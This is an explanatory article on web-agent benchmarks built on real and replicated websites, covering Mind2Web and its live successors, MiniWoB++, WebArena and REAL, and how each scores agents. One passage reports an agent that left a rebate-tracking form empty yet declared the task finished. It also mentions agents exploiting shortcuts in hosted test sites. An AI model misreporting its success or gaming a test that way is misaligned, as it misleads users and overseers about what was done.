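# Web navigation benchmarks on real websites: Mind2Web, its live versions, and how they score progress

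## What does a web navigation benchmark measure?

A web navigation benchmark tests whether a computer program, called a web agent, can carry out a written request on a website, such as finding a rental van or filtering a shop's pajamas by price. The agent reads a web page, takes one action, such as clicking or typing, then reads the resulting page and repeats the process until it stops. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. Software called a scaffold converts each page into input for the model and converts the model's reply into a click or keystroke.

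Researchers and companies use web navigation benchmarks to compare agents and track their improvement. Much of this work started with Mind2Web, a collection of tasks that a group at Ohio State University published in 2023. Two later benchmarks, Mind2Web-Live and Online-Mind2Web, test agents on the same kind of task on live websites.

### One request from start to finish

One task in *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) is to find a minivan in Brooklyn from April 5 to April 8 for a renter aged 22. The researchers hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, to propose tasks like this and then perform them while a tool recorded every step. In this recording, the worker types "Brooklyn" into the box for the pick-up and return location, clicks "Brooklyn, NY, US" in the list of suggestions, and then clicks the pick-up date, which still shows March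 19, 2023. The worker still has to enter the travel dates, the renter's age and the type of vehicle. A request to find something ends at the page of search results, without a click on any item, so this task is complete when the page lists minivans for that place, those dates and that renter.

A trajectory is the sequence of pages and actions in one attempt. The reference trajectory is the one the human annotator recorded. Reference trajectories in Mind2Web average 7.3 actions. The request doesn't specify a route, so someone else might choose the type of vehicle before the dates, or reach the rental form through a search engine, and end up with the same list of minivans. Web agents are hard to score largely because a task can be completed in different ways.

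### What the agent reads

An agent receives the rental page in one of three formats, or in a combination of them.

HTML is the code a browser uses to draw a page. The browser turns it into a tree of nested elements called the document object model (DOM). In the HTML of the rental page, the pick-up date is a button whose label gives the full date, with the number 19 nested two levels down inside it. Nearby menu entries for buying a car and managing a company fleet are irrelevant to the request. Such clutter is normal in Mind2Web, where pages have 1,135 elements on average. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) says the raw DOM can work for simple pages but is impractical for realistic web applications.

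Browsers also maintain an accessibility tree, a compact description of the page for screen readers and similar aids. It lists each element's role (button, link, text box) and label, and drops most of the markup. The agent in *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024), built to accompany Mind2Web-Live, filters this tree further, keeping mainly the elements a user can act on. It then numbers what remains, so a search box becomes a line like "[1] input 'search'". The date button on the rental page would become a similar line.

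However, an accessibility tree can hide important controls or list them in an order that a language model has trouble following, according to *Building Browser Agents*. Pan and colleagues ran into a related problem in their own software. The useful text for a button may sit in a neighboring element, and the software discards any text it cannot match to a control. The agent then has to choose among controls without knowing what some of them are for.

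The remaining option is a screenshot, which preserves layout and appearance and suits models that accept images. It usually shows only the part of the page that fits in the browser window. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) gives the example of a button further down the page, which an agent working from screenshots may have to scroll to before choosing. An agent working from the DOM or the accessibility tree may already have that button in its input.

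The form in which an agent receives a page affects its score, and the effect varies by model. *Read More, Think More* (2026) compared HTML with the accessibility tree on WorkArena, a benchmark of routine office tasks. The more capable commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1, completed more tasks with the full HTML, while weaker open models often did worse with it. Page design also affects scores. In *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt the same websites in the styles of different eras. The oldest designs look awkward, and some put the search box at the bottom of the page, but their simpler code often makes them easier for an agent that reads text.

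A benchmark score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compared six agents on identical tasks. SeeAct and Agent-E captured extended screenshots of the full page, while Browser Use, OpenAI's Operator and the two versions of Anthropic's Claude Computer Use captured only the visible part. This is a fair comparison of products, but it is weaker evidence of which underlying model is better at using the web.

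### What the agent can do

Mind2Web has three operations: click, type and select an option from a menu. Hovering over an element and pressing Enter count as clicks. Each action consists of an element and an operation, plus a value when the agent types or selects something, as in "pick-up location, type, Brooklyn".

On a live site an agent needs more actions than these. Pan and colleagues' list adds going straight to a web address, running a Google search, switching between browser tabs and going back. Going back is unnecessary on recorded pages because the agent never leaves the recorded route. On a live site it helps an agent recover from a mistake, but Pan and colleagues note that browser automation tools cannot fully restore a page to its state before an action.

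The agent also has to decide when to stop, and agents often get this wrong. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the task was to track a rebate at Menards, a chain of hardware stores, for a named customer with a given house number and zip code. The agent reached the page with the tracking form, left the form empty, and declared the task finished, saying it had guided the user to the right section. An agent's own report of success is therefore poor evidence that it succeeded, and a benchmark needs an independent check.

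### Tasks, an environment and a scoring rule

Every web navigation benchmark has a set of tasks, an environment where an agent attempts them, and a rule for scoring the attempts.

The wording of the tasks partly determines what a benchmark measures. Deng and colleagues wanted tasks that state a goal without giving instructions, such as "What is the weather for New York tomorrow?" A request that specified which field to fill in and which tab to choose would leave the agent no planning to do and would mostly test whether it can find those controls.

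Environments come in three types. An offline benchmark uses saved copies of pages, and the agent's actions change nothing. The pages can come from many real websites and are identical on every run, but, as Xue and colleagues point out, the agent cannot explore beyond the reference trajectory. In a controlled environment, the testers host a working website and can reset it after each attempt. Such sites range from the miniature pages of MiniWoB++ to those of *WebArena* (2023), which run on the same kind of software as real shops and forums and hold data imported from real sites. A live benchmark sends the agent to current public websites. This is closest to what a user would experience, but sites can change between runs, and the agent may meet CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. *WebArena* gives these as reasons for avoiding live sites, since they make it harder to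 compare systems fairly over time.

The environment also limits which tasks are possible. One sample request on *WebArena*'s website is to create an empty code repository under a given name, and another is to report on the user's latest order. Both need an account, and the first makes a lasting change, which is harmless on a site that the testers can wipe but might do harm on the public web. Pan and colleagues therefore left out tasks that require a login or that nobody could undo. Deng and colleagues, whose annotators recorded tasks on real sites, gave them a "fake" click for steps such as posting a comment or booking an appointment, which the tool recorded but did not perform. So the benchmarks on real websites, recorded or live, mostly measure finding, filtering and filling in, and provide much less evidence about agents that buy, book or post.

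Terms vary by author. Xue and colleagues call the controlled type a sandbox, and Ishmam and Marino call it simulated. In *WebRetriever*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026) classify MiniWoB++, WebArena and Mind2Web as "offline" because none of them connects to the public web. Their comparison table still separates the three by whether the agent can interact with the environment, which is possible in MiniWoB++ and WebArena but not in Mind2Web.

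Web navigation benchmarks score agents in four ways. Mind2Web compares each action with the corresponding action in a reference trajectory. WebArena checks only the final state, using a reference answer, a target web address or a validation script (*WebAgent-R1*, 2025). Mind2Web-Live gives credit for reaching checkpoints along the way, which Pan and colleagues call key nodes. In Online-Mind2Web, a person or a language model judges the trajectory.

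The methods can give different results for the same attempt. Suppose an agent looking for the Brooklyn van picks the vehicle type at a step where the reference trajectory has a click on the date. It fails that step under the comparison with recorded actions, and therefore fails the whole task, even if its route would have led to the right list of vans. It could still pass under any of the other methods.

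### Three benchmarks with similar names

Three of the benchmarks mentioned so far have similar names, so their results are easy to confuse.

| | Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2023 | June 2024 | April 2025 |
| Made by | Ohio State University | iMean AI and Carnegie Mellon University | Ohio State University and University of California, Berkeley |
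| Pages | recorded copies | live sites | live sites |
| Size | 2,350 tasks on 137 sites | 542 tasks, 104 of them for testing | 300 tasks on 136 sites |
| Scoring | match to recorded actions | key nodes | verdict by people or by a model |

Mind2Web-Live and Online-Mind2Web can both claim to be the live version of Mind2Web. Pan and colleagues, who annotated every Mind2Web-Live task afresh on the live websites, present it as a refined version of the original dataset. The Ohio State group that made Mind2Web calls its own successor, Online-Mind2Web, "the online version of Mind2Web" on its dataset page. The same benchmark is described on a Princeton University leaderboard as "the live, online version of Mind2Web".

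The two also overlap in content. Of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues took 167 unchanged from Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 themselves. But a score on one can't be converted into a score on the other, because the scoring and the rules for attempting a task differ. The organizers of the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard tell entrants to start each task at the named website and warn them against starting from Google, whereas a Google search is one of the standard actions in Pan and colleagues' agent.

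The names WebCanvas and *Mind2Web 2* can also cause confusion. WebCanvas is the framework Pan and colleagues used to build Mind2Web-Live, but some authors also use the name for the benchmark itself. Ishmam and Marino list WebCanvas among the live benchmarks, while Dong and colleagues list the same work as Mind2Web-Live. The OSU NLP Group's *Mind2Web 2* tests systems that search the web at length and write an answer with citations, and its scoring is based on that answer. Despite the number in its name, it is not a new edition of Mind2Web.

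## How do controlled environments such as MiniWoB++ differ from real websites?

Controlled environments range from MiniWoB++, where each page holds a single exercise such as clicking a named button or forwarding an email, to copies of whole shops and forums. All are simpler than the public web in some respect, but testers can fix the conditions and repeat them.

### Inside MiniWoB++

Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017), in *World of Bits*, wanted to train agents on web tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward for each attempt. This takes a very large number of attempts, so the pages have to reset automatically and a computer has to calculate the reward. Their solution included MiniWoB, a collection of miniature pages written for the purpose. Liu, Guu and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using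 Workflow-Guided Exploration*, added harder tasks under the name MiniWoB++, which most people now use for the whole set.

Each MiniWoB++ task fits in a space of 160 by 210 pixels, smaller than a playing card on an ordinary monitor. The simplest tasks take a single click. In the example on the *Basic Usage* page of the Farama Foundation's current documentation, the instruction is "Click button ONE." The page has five elements: the body, two nested containers, and two buttons labeled ONE and TWO. The agent receives the instruction, a screenshot and a numbered list of the elements. It clicks element 4, the correct button, and the attempt ends. The reward is about 0.8 out of 1 because two seconds have passed on the timer.

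Longer exercises work the same way. To forward Bob's message to Alice, the agent clicks Bob's email, clicks "Forward", types Alice's address and clicks "Send". The reward comes only at the end, and in Liu and colleagues' version it is +1 for the right result and −1 for anything else. The current software still reduces a positive reward as time runs out, and on some tasks it gives part of the reward for a partly correct answer. Most published results ignore both rules and count only successes and failures, according to the Farama Foundation's *Reward* page. The pages also keep running while a model chooses its next action, although *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) reports that this matters little on most tasks.

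Every attempt at a MiniWoB++ task starts with a random draw. For the flight-booking exercise, the Farama Foundation's *book-flight* page lists four things that vary: the two airports, the date, and whether the user wants the cheapest or the shortest flight. Testers can give two agents the same version by supplying a seed, a number that fixes the draw, but the Farama Foundation marks 25 of its 128 environments as not fully repeatable. The reasons include animations that depend on the computer's clock and widgets that keep their old state after a reset.

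Shi and colleagues also used real websites. Crowd workers wrote questions and demonstrated how to answer them on public sites, while the researchers recorded the web traffic so that they could replay the sites offline. As in Mind2Web, an agent can visit only the recorded pages, and *WebArena* later criticized both for this limit.

### From 28 elements to more than a thousand

Deng and colleagues compared Mind2Web with earlier datasets, including MiniWoB++ and WebShop, a simulated online shop from 2022.

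| | Websites or environments | Elements per page | Actions per task | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB++ | 100 simplified pages | 28 | 3.6 | step by step |
| WebShop | 1 simplified shop | 38 | 11.3 | goal only |
| Mind2Web | 137 real sites | 1,135 | 7.3 | goal only |

A real page in this comparison has about forty times as many elements as a MiniWoB++ page. On the small page, an agent can consider every element, and even a random click has a fair chance of being useful. Liu and colleagues rebuilt the flight-search form of Alaska Airlines' mobile site inside MiniWoB and estimated that a random agent had less than a 1 in 100 billion billion chance of earning any reward. The form had over 200 elements and took at least 11 actions, some on date pickers and autocomplete boxes. Current agents still have to find the right element among hundreds of irrelevant ones, often with several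 that look alike, though they don't start from random clicks.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot recover from mistakes would finish about 68% of tasks that take 3.6 steps, but only 46% of those that take 7.3. Liu and colleagues saw a much steeper drop in one comparison. An agent trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning ticked the right checkboxes in 98% of attempts when the task took up to 7 steps, and in none when it took up to 13. It tended to press "Submit" before it had ticked every box. Length is a poor measure of realism, though, since WebShop has longer tasks than Mind2Web but pages nearly as small as MiniWoB++'s.

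The difference in instructions is less clear-cut than the table suggests. "Click button ONE." specifies the exact action, while the flight-booking exercise gives a goal and the agent must work out which fields to fill. But the agent doesn't have to find the form, because the page contains nothing else. On the car rental site, it has to ignore the menus for buying a car and managing a company fleet.

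A real website also depends on a server that looks up prices and availability, and sometimes responds slowly or with an error. For the Alaska Airlines copy, Liu and colleagues replaced the server with a short program inside the page and fixed the date at March 1, 2017. After one demonstration, their agent earned an average reward of 0.97 on round-trip searches, compared with 0.57 for Shi and colleagues' system after about 80 demonstrations. On a harder version, with passenger numbers and seat types, Liu and colleagues' agent earned 0.86. The reward depended on the share of fields the agent filled in correctly, so a search with one wrong airport still earned most of it. The agent had also trained on this same form, so its score doesn't show that it could use another airline's site.

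### Fuller replicas

WebShop moved from single exercises to a shop with a search page, product pages and a purchase button, stocked with product data from Amazon. The agent receives a product description, finds a matching item, chooses options such as size and buys it. The software scores the purchase by its attributes, options and price. WebShop has 12,087 tasks, according to slides from the business-software company ServiceNow (2024), but all of them involve shopping in the same store.

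The WebArena team at Carnegie Mellon University covered a wider range of websites. They sorted about 200 examples from their own browsing histories into types and built one site for each of the four main types: a shop, a discussion forum, a site for sharing code, and the back office of an online store. They also added a map and a copy of the English Wikipedia. According to *Environment Maps* (2026), the shop and its back office run on Magento, the forum on Postmill and the code site on GitLab. The agent acts as a user with an account and a history, so a task can be to find out when that user last bought shampoo.

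WebArena has 812 tasks, generated from 241 templates by changing names and other details. Variants of one template can differ a lot in difficulty, so an agent may pass one and fail another. For example, copying one named code repository takes a few clicks, while copying every repository that belongs to Facebook means repeating the operation many times.

*REAL* (Garg, Caples and colleagues, 2025) provides 112 tasks on eleven replicas of commercial sites, including Staynb for Airbnb, Omnizon for Amazon and UDriver for Uber. In one task, the agent must book the last place the user stayed in London for given dates and message the landlord about the booking. Prices, messages and dates stay the same between runs.

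### Checking the final state

One WebArena task is to post a question asking whether the user needs a car in New York City. When the agent stops, the checking program finds the address of the newest post, opens the page and extracts its text. The attempt passes if the address contains "/f/nyc", the forum's New York section, and the text contains "a car in NYC". The result doesn't depend on whether the agent reached that section through a menu, a search or a typed address.

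The check is only as accurate as the condition written for it. Under this rule, a post in the right section reading "I sold a car in NYC" would pass, and one reading "Do I need a car in New York?" would fail.

When a WebArena task asks for an answer, a program compares the agent's reply with a stored one. Sometimes the text must be identical, and sometimes it only has to include certain words, such as a customer's name and email address. Where many wordings are possible, a language model decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. WebArena also includes impossible tasks, such as finding the telephone number of a shop that doesn't list one, to test whether an agent will invent an answer. But when the instructions told a GPT-4 agent that it could stop at impossible tasks, it gave up on 54.9% of the feasible ones.

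For an action such as a booking, REAL compares the website's stored data before and after the attempt, and every expected change has to match exactly. For a question, a language model grades the answer against a rubric. A task that involves both, such as finding an earlier London stay and booking it again, passes only if both parts pass.

### What control buys and what it costs

Because the testers own the site, they can check its data directly to see whether a booking or a post exists. An agent can still succeed after opening the wrong menu, backing out and trying another route. Resetting the site undoes every change, so tasks can include purchases and messages, and two agents tested months apart can start from the same data. Testers can also create conditions they could not produce on a public site. For example, Garg and colleagues' replicas can simulate a slow connection or a failed request.

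All this is particularly valuable for training, where an agent may need thousands of attempts with a reward after each.

The main drawback of controlled environments is that they include fewer sites. WebArena has four main sites and REAL has eleven, compared with 137 in Mind2Web, and a developer who tests repeatedly on the same shop can end up with an agent tuned to that shop. Garg and colleagues also warn that agents can exploit shortcuts in hosted sites that real ones don't offer. REAL's replicas are simplified too, with the agent already logged in, no CAPTCHAs, and some AI-generated content.

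Self-hosted benchmarks also age. A replica keeps the design it was built with while the real site changes, and parts of the replica can become unavailable. *Web$hell* (2026) ran WebArena's tasks but left out 23 of the 812 because the Wikipedia data was no longer available to download.

The checks have needed a lot of repair. *AgentOccam* (2024) describes a forum task for which the checking program opens the wrong page, and others where a more complete answer than the stored one fails. One set of shopping tasks asks the agent to "draft" an email to the shop owner without specifying whether to send it. Wrong answers could also pass, because according to *Surfer 2* (2025), 176 tasks required only that certain text appear somewhere in the answer, while 45 required an exact match. *Surfer 2* corrected tasks and changed the method of judging, which may well have made its score more accurate but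 also made it harder to compare with others. *AgentOccam* dealt with the comparison problem by rerunning a rival agent under its modified checks.

WebArena-Verified is a more general repair. Researchers audited all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and replaced the loose text matching. *WebArena Verified* reports about 11% fewer false negatives, meaning correct attempts marked as failures, for the one agent tested. The software checks recorded traffic between the browser and the site, such as the request sent when an agent submits a post. It no longer uses a language model as judge, according to ServiceNow's *WebArena Verified* documentation. In a preliminary comparison in *Environment Maps*, custom checks in the original style passed some attempts that the traffic record showed had failed.

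*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) used the revised instructions but still excluded 42 of the 623 single-site tasks as too ambiguous or impossible to complete reliably. The traffic check also did not suit its agent, which can use a site's programming interface instead of clicking through pages, so the paper introduced a check that works for both methods. Scores reported as "WebArena" can therefore cover 812, 789 or 581 tasks and follow different rules.

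### Scores, and whether they carry over to real sites

Agents were already doing well on much of MiniWoB++ in 2018. Liu and colleagues' system solved most of the original MiniWoB tasks they tried. On eleven more tasks, most of them harder, it scored 100% on four, 99% on the email inbox and 0% on one that required acting on every matching post in a social media feed. But they trained it separately on each task, with 3 to 10 demonstrations, and they kept just the 40 of the 80 original tasks that needed only clicking and typing. A present-day score would measure something different, because the testing toolkit EvalScope, for example, runs a general-purpose model on 125 tasks, with five seeds each in the full version.

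In WebArena's 2023 tests, the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks. Computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of 170, and half of their failures came from misreading the request or leaving the answer or task incomplete. Model developers tend to report newer benchmarks. As of October 2026, the highest WebArena score on a list kept by Steel.dev, a company that sells browser services for agents, was 74.3%, from a February system running on the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. That score excludes 13 tasks, and the students worked on a smaller sample, so the four-point gap shows only roughly how close agents have come to people.

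OpenAI reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified, compared with 65.4% for GPT-5.2. Some newer hosted benchmarks are harder. The best agent on WebArena-Pro, which covers more applications and includes audio and video, completed 37.0% of tasks in May 2026, according to Marzia Nouri's profile at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. *WebArena-Infinity* (Zhou, 2026) addressed the shortage of sites by having AI agents build them from material such as user manuals. Agents did notably worse on the resulting ten sites and 1,260 tasks than on hand-built benchmarks.

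Scores on controlled sites have not reliably predicted success on real ones, and they can be too high or too low. Dong and colleagues argue that hosted environments produce scores that differ from real performance, which would normally mean that agents do worse on the live web. Yet GPT-5.4 scored 67.3% on WebArena-Verified and 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. The tasks probably explain much of this difference. WebArena includes requests to edit a store's records or manage a code project, whereas Online-Mind2Web mostly involves finding and filtering. The benchmarks are also scored differently, and the model saw page code and screenshots in one test but only screenshots in the other.

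OpenAI's announcement also quotes a customer who tried GPT-5.4 on about 30,000 portals for property taxes and homeowners' associations and reported 95% success on the first attempt. This is encouraging evidence from outside a benchmark, but it covers one narrow kind of work and OpenAI chose the quotation. A more direct test of whether performance on replicas carries over to real websites would give an agent the same request on Airbnb and on its replica, Staynb, and compare the results. Garg and colleagues' best score in 2025, 41.07% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, comes from the replicas alone.

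## How does Mind2Web test an agent on recorded pages?

Each test item in Mind2Web consists of a request, one saved page from a person's session, and the actions that person had taken up to that point. The agent predicts the next action, and a program compares the prediction with what the person did. The test then moves on to the next saved page, whether or not the prediction was right.

### Collecting the tasks

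Deng and colleagues divided five broad domains (travel, shopping, entertainment, service and information) into 31 narrower ones. They picked three to five sites in each, guided by Similarweb's ranking of popular websites in the United States. They kept only sites that their recording tool could access without problems, which probably excluded many that block automated browsers. The resulting 137 sites are mostly in English.

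Mechanical Turk workers wrote the tasks. They needed at least 1,000 approved jobs, an approval rate above 98%, and a pass on a qualification test. Each worker chose a site and, for inspiration, saw ten sample tasks drawn at random from 50 that ChatGPT had written for it. The researchers rejected proposals that copied the samples closely, and they stopped offering a site once it had about 20 tasks, to keep popular sites from dominating. Workers earned 5 cents for a batch of up to five proposals and 80 cents for each approved task. The tasks are therefore plausible uses of a site, but they don't come from records of what people actually do there.

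Workers then demonstrated their own tasks. They first practiced on the live site, closed any pop-ups, solved any CAPTCHAs, undid their changes, and returned to the home page. Once recording began, a worker clicked an element, and the tool highlighted it but blocked the click. The worker then chose an operation from a menu in a separate window, and the tool carried it out in the browser. Mind2Web scores the element and the operation separately.

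The researchers checked all 2,411 demonstrations, discarded 61 and kept 2,350. They removed unnecessary steps from 187 of these and reworded 390 task descriptions, about one in six, to match the recorded actions more closely. As a result, the recordings have no wrong turns and almost no advertisements to close. That makes the scoring less ambiguous, but the test doesn't cover some of the nuisances an agent meets on the live web.

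### What a saved page contains

For each step, the dataset stores one file with the complete page code and another with the DOM and the layout and style of its elements. It also includes a log of the traffic between browser and website and a trace of the whole session. Researchers might be able to replay parts of a site from the traffic log, but the standard test doesn't use it. Because the recorded pages never change, a task that asks for a rental in April 2023 can still be used years later.

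Before giving a page's HTML to a model, Deng and colleagues also removed elements that were invisible or carried little meaning, which cut the average page from 1,135 elements to 580. This kept the correct element at 94.7% of steps in the training data.

Mind2Web's original agent used only text. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, matched each page with its screenshot and had people check that the screenshot had rendered correctly and showed the target element. The cleaned version, Multimodal-Mind2Web, has fewer test tasks than the original, and many recent papers use it.

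### Three test splits

Deng and colleagues split the tasks in stages to test how well an agent's skill extends beyond the sites it trained on. They first held out all tasks in the information and service domains, then ten websites from the other three domains. They used a random 20% of the remaining tasks for testing and the rest for training.

| Split | Tasks in Mind2Web | Tasks in Multimodal-Mind2Web | What the agent has not trained on |
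|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,009 | 1,009 | |
| Cross-task | 252 | 177 | these particular tasks |
| Cross-website | 177 | 142 | these websites |
| Cross-domain | 912 | 694 | any site in the information or service domain |

The number 177 appears twice by coincidence. The splits also differ in task length, with Zheng and colleagues counting 7.6 actions per task in the cleaned cross-task split and 5.9 in the cleaned cross-domain split. A difference in scores between the two therefore doesn't come only from how familiar the sites are.

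### Scoring one step

Four metrics apply to every split.

**Element accuracy** is the share of steps at which the agent chose an acceptable element. Clicking different elements can have the same effect, so the scoring program finds the nearest clickable element at or above the recorded one in the page's tree, then accepts that element and every visible element inside its rectangle. On the minivan page, the button for the pick-up date and the number 19 nested inside it would both count.

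**Operation F1** measures how closely the predicted operation, with any text the agent enters, matches the recorded one. *F1* is a standard measure of overlap. *SkillLens* (2026) writes it out for Mind2Web: if *A* is the set of words in the recorded operation and *P* the set in the prediction, then

F1 = 2 × |*A* ∩ *P*| / (|*A*| + |*P*|).

The recorded action at the first step of the minivan task is "type Brooklyn". If the agent predicts "type Brooklyn NY", its three words include both of the recorded words, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.8. A click has no text to compare, so its score is 1 or 0.

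Operation F1 does not depend on which element the agent chose, and most steps are clicks. *Why Generate a Click?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts 781 clicks among 973 cross-website steps. A program that always answered "click" would score about 80% on those steps, so a high operation F1 is weak evidence of skill.

**Step success rate** is the share of steps where the agent picks an acceptable element and its operation completely matches the recorded one. "Type Brooklyn NY" fails even though its F1 is 0.8.

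**Task success rate** is the share of tasks in which every step succeeded.

Deng and colleagues compute the share of correct steps within each task and then average over tasks, so a short task counts as much as a long one. *SkillLens* instead pools all the steps, as does *SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) for step success. If an agent gets all three steps of one task right and three of the twelve steps of another, its step success rate is 62.5% averaged by task but 40% (6 out of 15) when pooled.

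### The correct history

At every step, the agent receives the recorded earlier actions, not its own. Suppose an agent gets the first step of the minivan task wrong by clicking the menu for buying a car. The next test item still shows the rental form with "Brooklyn" filled in, and the history still includes typing "Brooklyn".

Step success rate therefore measures whether an agent can pick the next action from a position that a person reached correctly. The agent never has to notice its own mistakes. It also doesn't have to decide when the task is done, because the recording fixes the number of steps. The history shows the agent part of the person's route, which hints at what to do next.

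Task success rate has the opposite problem, because one wrong step out of seven or eight fails the whole task. Zheng and colleagues tested Flan-T5-XL, a language model trained on Mind2Web, on a sample of 90 tasks. It succeeded on 4 of them (4.4%). When they allowed one wrong step per task, it succeeded on 22 (24.4%), so 18 tasks had failed on exactly one step. Some steps marked wrong may also belong to a different but valid route.

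### MindAct, the first baseline

Deng and colleagues built an agent called MindAct to show what was possible on their dataset. It works in two stages because a full page was too long or too expensive to process with the language models of 2023.

In the first stage, DeBERTa, a language model with 86 million parameters, ranks the elements on the page. It is small enough to run on each element separately. Given the request, the previous actions and a short description of one element, it scores how well that element fits the next step. The description covers the tag, text and main attributes of the element, its parent and its children. The 50 elements with the highest scores go on to the second stage. The correct element was among them at 88.9% of cross-task steps, 85.3% of cross-website steps and 85.7% of cross-domain steps. The second stage can't choose an element that the first has dropped,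 so MindAct's element accuracy can't exceed these figures.

In the second stage, a larger language model answers multiple-choice questions. For each question, it receives a trimmed copy of the page with only the candidates and their neighbors, and a list of up to five candidates plus "None of the above". The model also writes the operation and any text to enter. In the minivan task, after the person has selected Brooklyn, one question offers the menu for buying a car, the entry for fleet management and the pick-up date. The correct answer is the date, with the operation "click". Fifty candidates make ten questions in the first round. The elements the model selects go into new groups, and the rounds continue until one element remains or the model has rejected them all.

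A Flan-T5 model of the smallest size had a cross-task step success rate of 17.5% when it had to write out the target element itself. A model of the same size reached 41.0% with the multiple-choice format. The table gives step success, then task success, as percentages.

| Model in the second stage | Cross-task | Cross-website | Cross-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 base | 41.0 / 4.0 | 29.5 / 1.7 | 31.6 / 1.6 |
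| Flan-T5 large | 50.3 / 7.1 | 35.3 / 1.1 | 37.3 / 2.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 52.0 / 5.2 | 38.9 / 5.1 | 39.6 / 2.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.4 / 0.8 | 16.2 / 0.6 | 18.6 / 1.0 |
| GPT-4 (50 tasks per split) | 36.2 / 2.0 | 30.1 / 2.0 | 26.4 / 2.0 |

The Flan-T5 models were trained on the 1,009 training tasks, while the two GPT models received only three worked examples in their prompts, so the comparison favors Flan-T5. GPT-3.5 often answered "None of the above", apparently because no single click on the current page would finish the task. GPT-4 completed one of 50 tasks in each split, a success rate of 2.0%.

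All the Flan-T5 models did much better on familiar websites than on new ones, but whether a new website's domain was familiar made little difference. Deng and colleagues concluded that the difficulty comes mainly from how individual sites are designed. A model may have learned the general steps for booking something but still fail to find the right control on an unfamiliar page.

### From 52% of steps to 5% of tasks

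Flan-T5 XL got 52.0% of cross-task steps right and completed 5.2% of the tasks, or 13 out of 252. If each step independently had a 52% chance of success, and every task had the dataset's average of 7.3 steps, the chance of completing a task would be 0.52 to the power 7.3, or about 0.8%. At that much lower rate, the model would have completed about 2 tasks.

Varying task length explains part of the difference. An agent that gets each step right 52% of the time would complete 14% of three-step tasks but only 0.04% of twelve-step tasks. If half the tasks had three steps and half had twelve, the average length would be 7.5, close to the real figure, but the agent would complete about 7% of the tasks, nearly all of them short. Calculating from the average length leaves out these successes because the success rate falls steeply with each extra step.

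Tasks also vary in difficulty, which has the same effect even when they are all equally long. Suppose every task has seven steps, and an agent gets 70% of steps right on half the tasks and 34% on the other half. Its average is still 52%. It would complete about 8% of the easier tasks and almost none of the harder ones, for an overall rate of about 4%, compared with 1% if every step had a 52% chance of success. On a real site, one success probably makes the next more likely, because an agent that can read the site's menus at one step can usually read them at the next.

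Later results suggest that both effects contribute. *AdaptAgent* (Verma, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the SeeAct agent running on GPT-4o. The agent got 58.6% of cross-task steps right and completed 15.4% of the tasks. If its steps had succeeded independently, it would have completed less than 2%. It completed 56.7% of tasks with up to three actions, 13.7% of those with four to nine, and none with ten or more. Length alone can't account for the 56.7%, because even two independent steps, each with a 58.6% chance of success, would both succeed only 34% of the time. The agent must also have been more accurate at each step on the short tasks.

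A step success rate therefore can't be converted into a task success rate, and the two can rank agents differently. In the cross-task split, Flan-T5 large got fewer steps right than Flan-T5 XL but completed more tasks, 18 compared with 13. With so few successes, the difference could easily be due to chance. The ranking by steps is more stable. When Deng and colleagues ran the XL model five times with the answer options in different random groups, its step success rate had a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

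### Overlap between training and test tasks

Some test tasks in the cross-task split closely resemble training tasks, although the split is meant to contain new tasks on familiar sites. Verma and colleagues compared the wording of training and test tasks using Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the total number of distinct words across both. One training task is to find the cheapest flight from London to New York on May 9, and one test task is to find the cheapest flight from New York to Toronto on April 29. As worded in the dataset, they share 8 of 16 distinct words, a similarity of 0.5. In another pair, one task is to add *Prometheus* to a watchlist and the other is to add *The Wire*. These share only 3 of 7 distinct words, although the steps are probably almost identical, so word overlap can understate how alike two tasks are.

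An agent trained on one task of such a pair could pass the other by repeating the same clicks with a different name or date. To prevent this, Verma and colleagues pooled the training and cross-task sets, compared all the tasks on each website, and moved the ones least similar to any other into a new test set. Both sets kept their original sizes. The new test set may also be harder because the tasks least like the others are likely to be unusual.

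They describe the overlap as substantial but give examples instead of a count, and it is unclear how far it raised published scores. The overlap could explain some of Flan-T5 XL's 13-point advantage in step success on familiar sites, which Deng and colleagues attributed to the difficulty of new websites. SeeAct with GPT-4o, which Verma and colleagues prompted without training it on Mind2Web, had a smaller advantage. It got 56.3% of steps right in their amended cross-task set, 49.9% on new websites and 53.7% in new domains. For a trained agent, the cross-website and cross-domain splits are the safer evidence because their websites do not appear in the training data.

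### How researchers use the offline test now

Zheng and colleagues left task success out of their main offline results because the metric does not allow an agent to explore or correct an error. Several 2026 papers also report only step-level results.

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, tested a way to improve an agent without training it further. At each step, the agent generates a first choice and eight alternatives, and the researchers draw each proposed click on its own copy of the screenshot. A second model estimates how likely each action is to be right, and an alternative replaces the first choice only if it scores clearly higher. Averaged over the three splits of Multimodal-Mind2Web, this raised one small model's step success rate from 38.0% to 50.8%. Recorded steps suit this experiment because every method chooses from the same candidates on the same pages.

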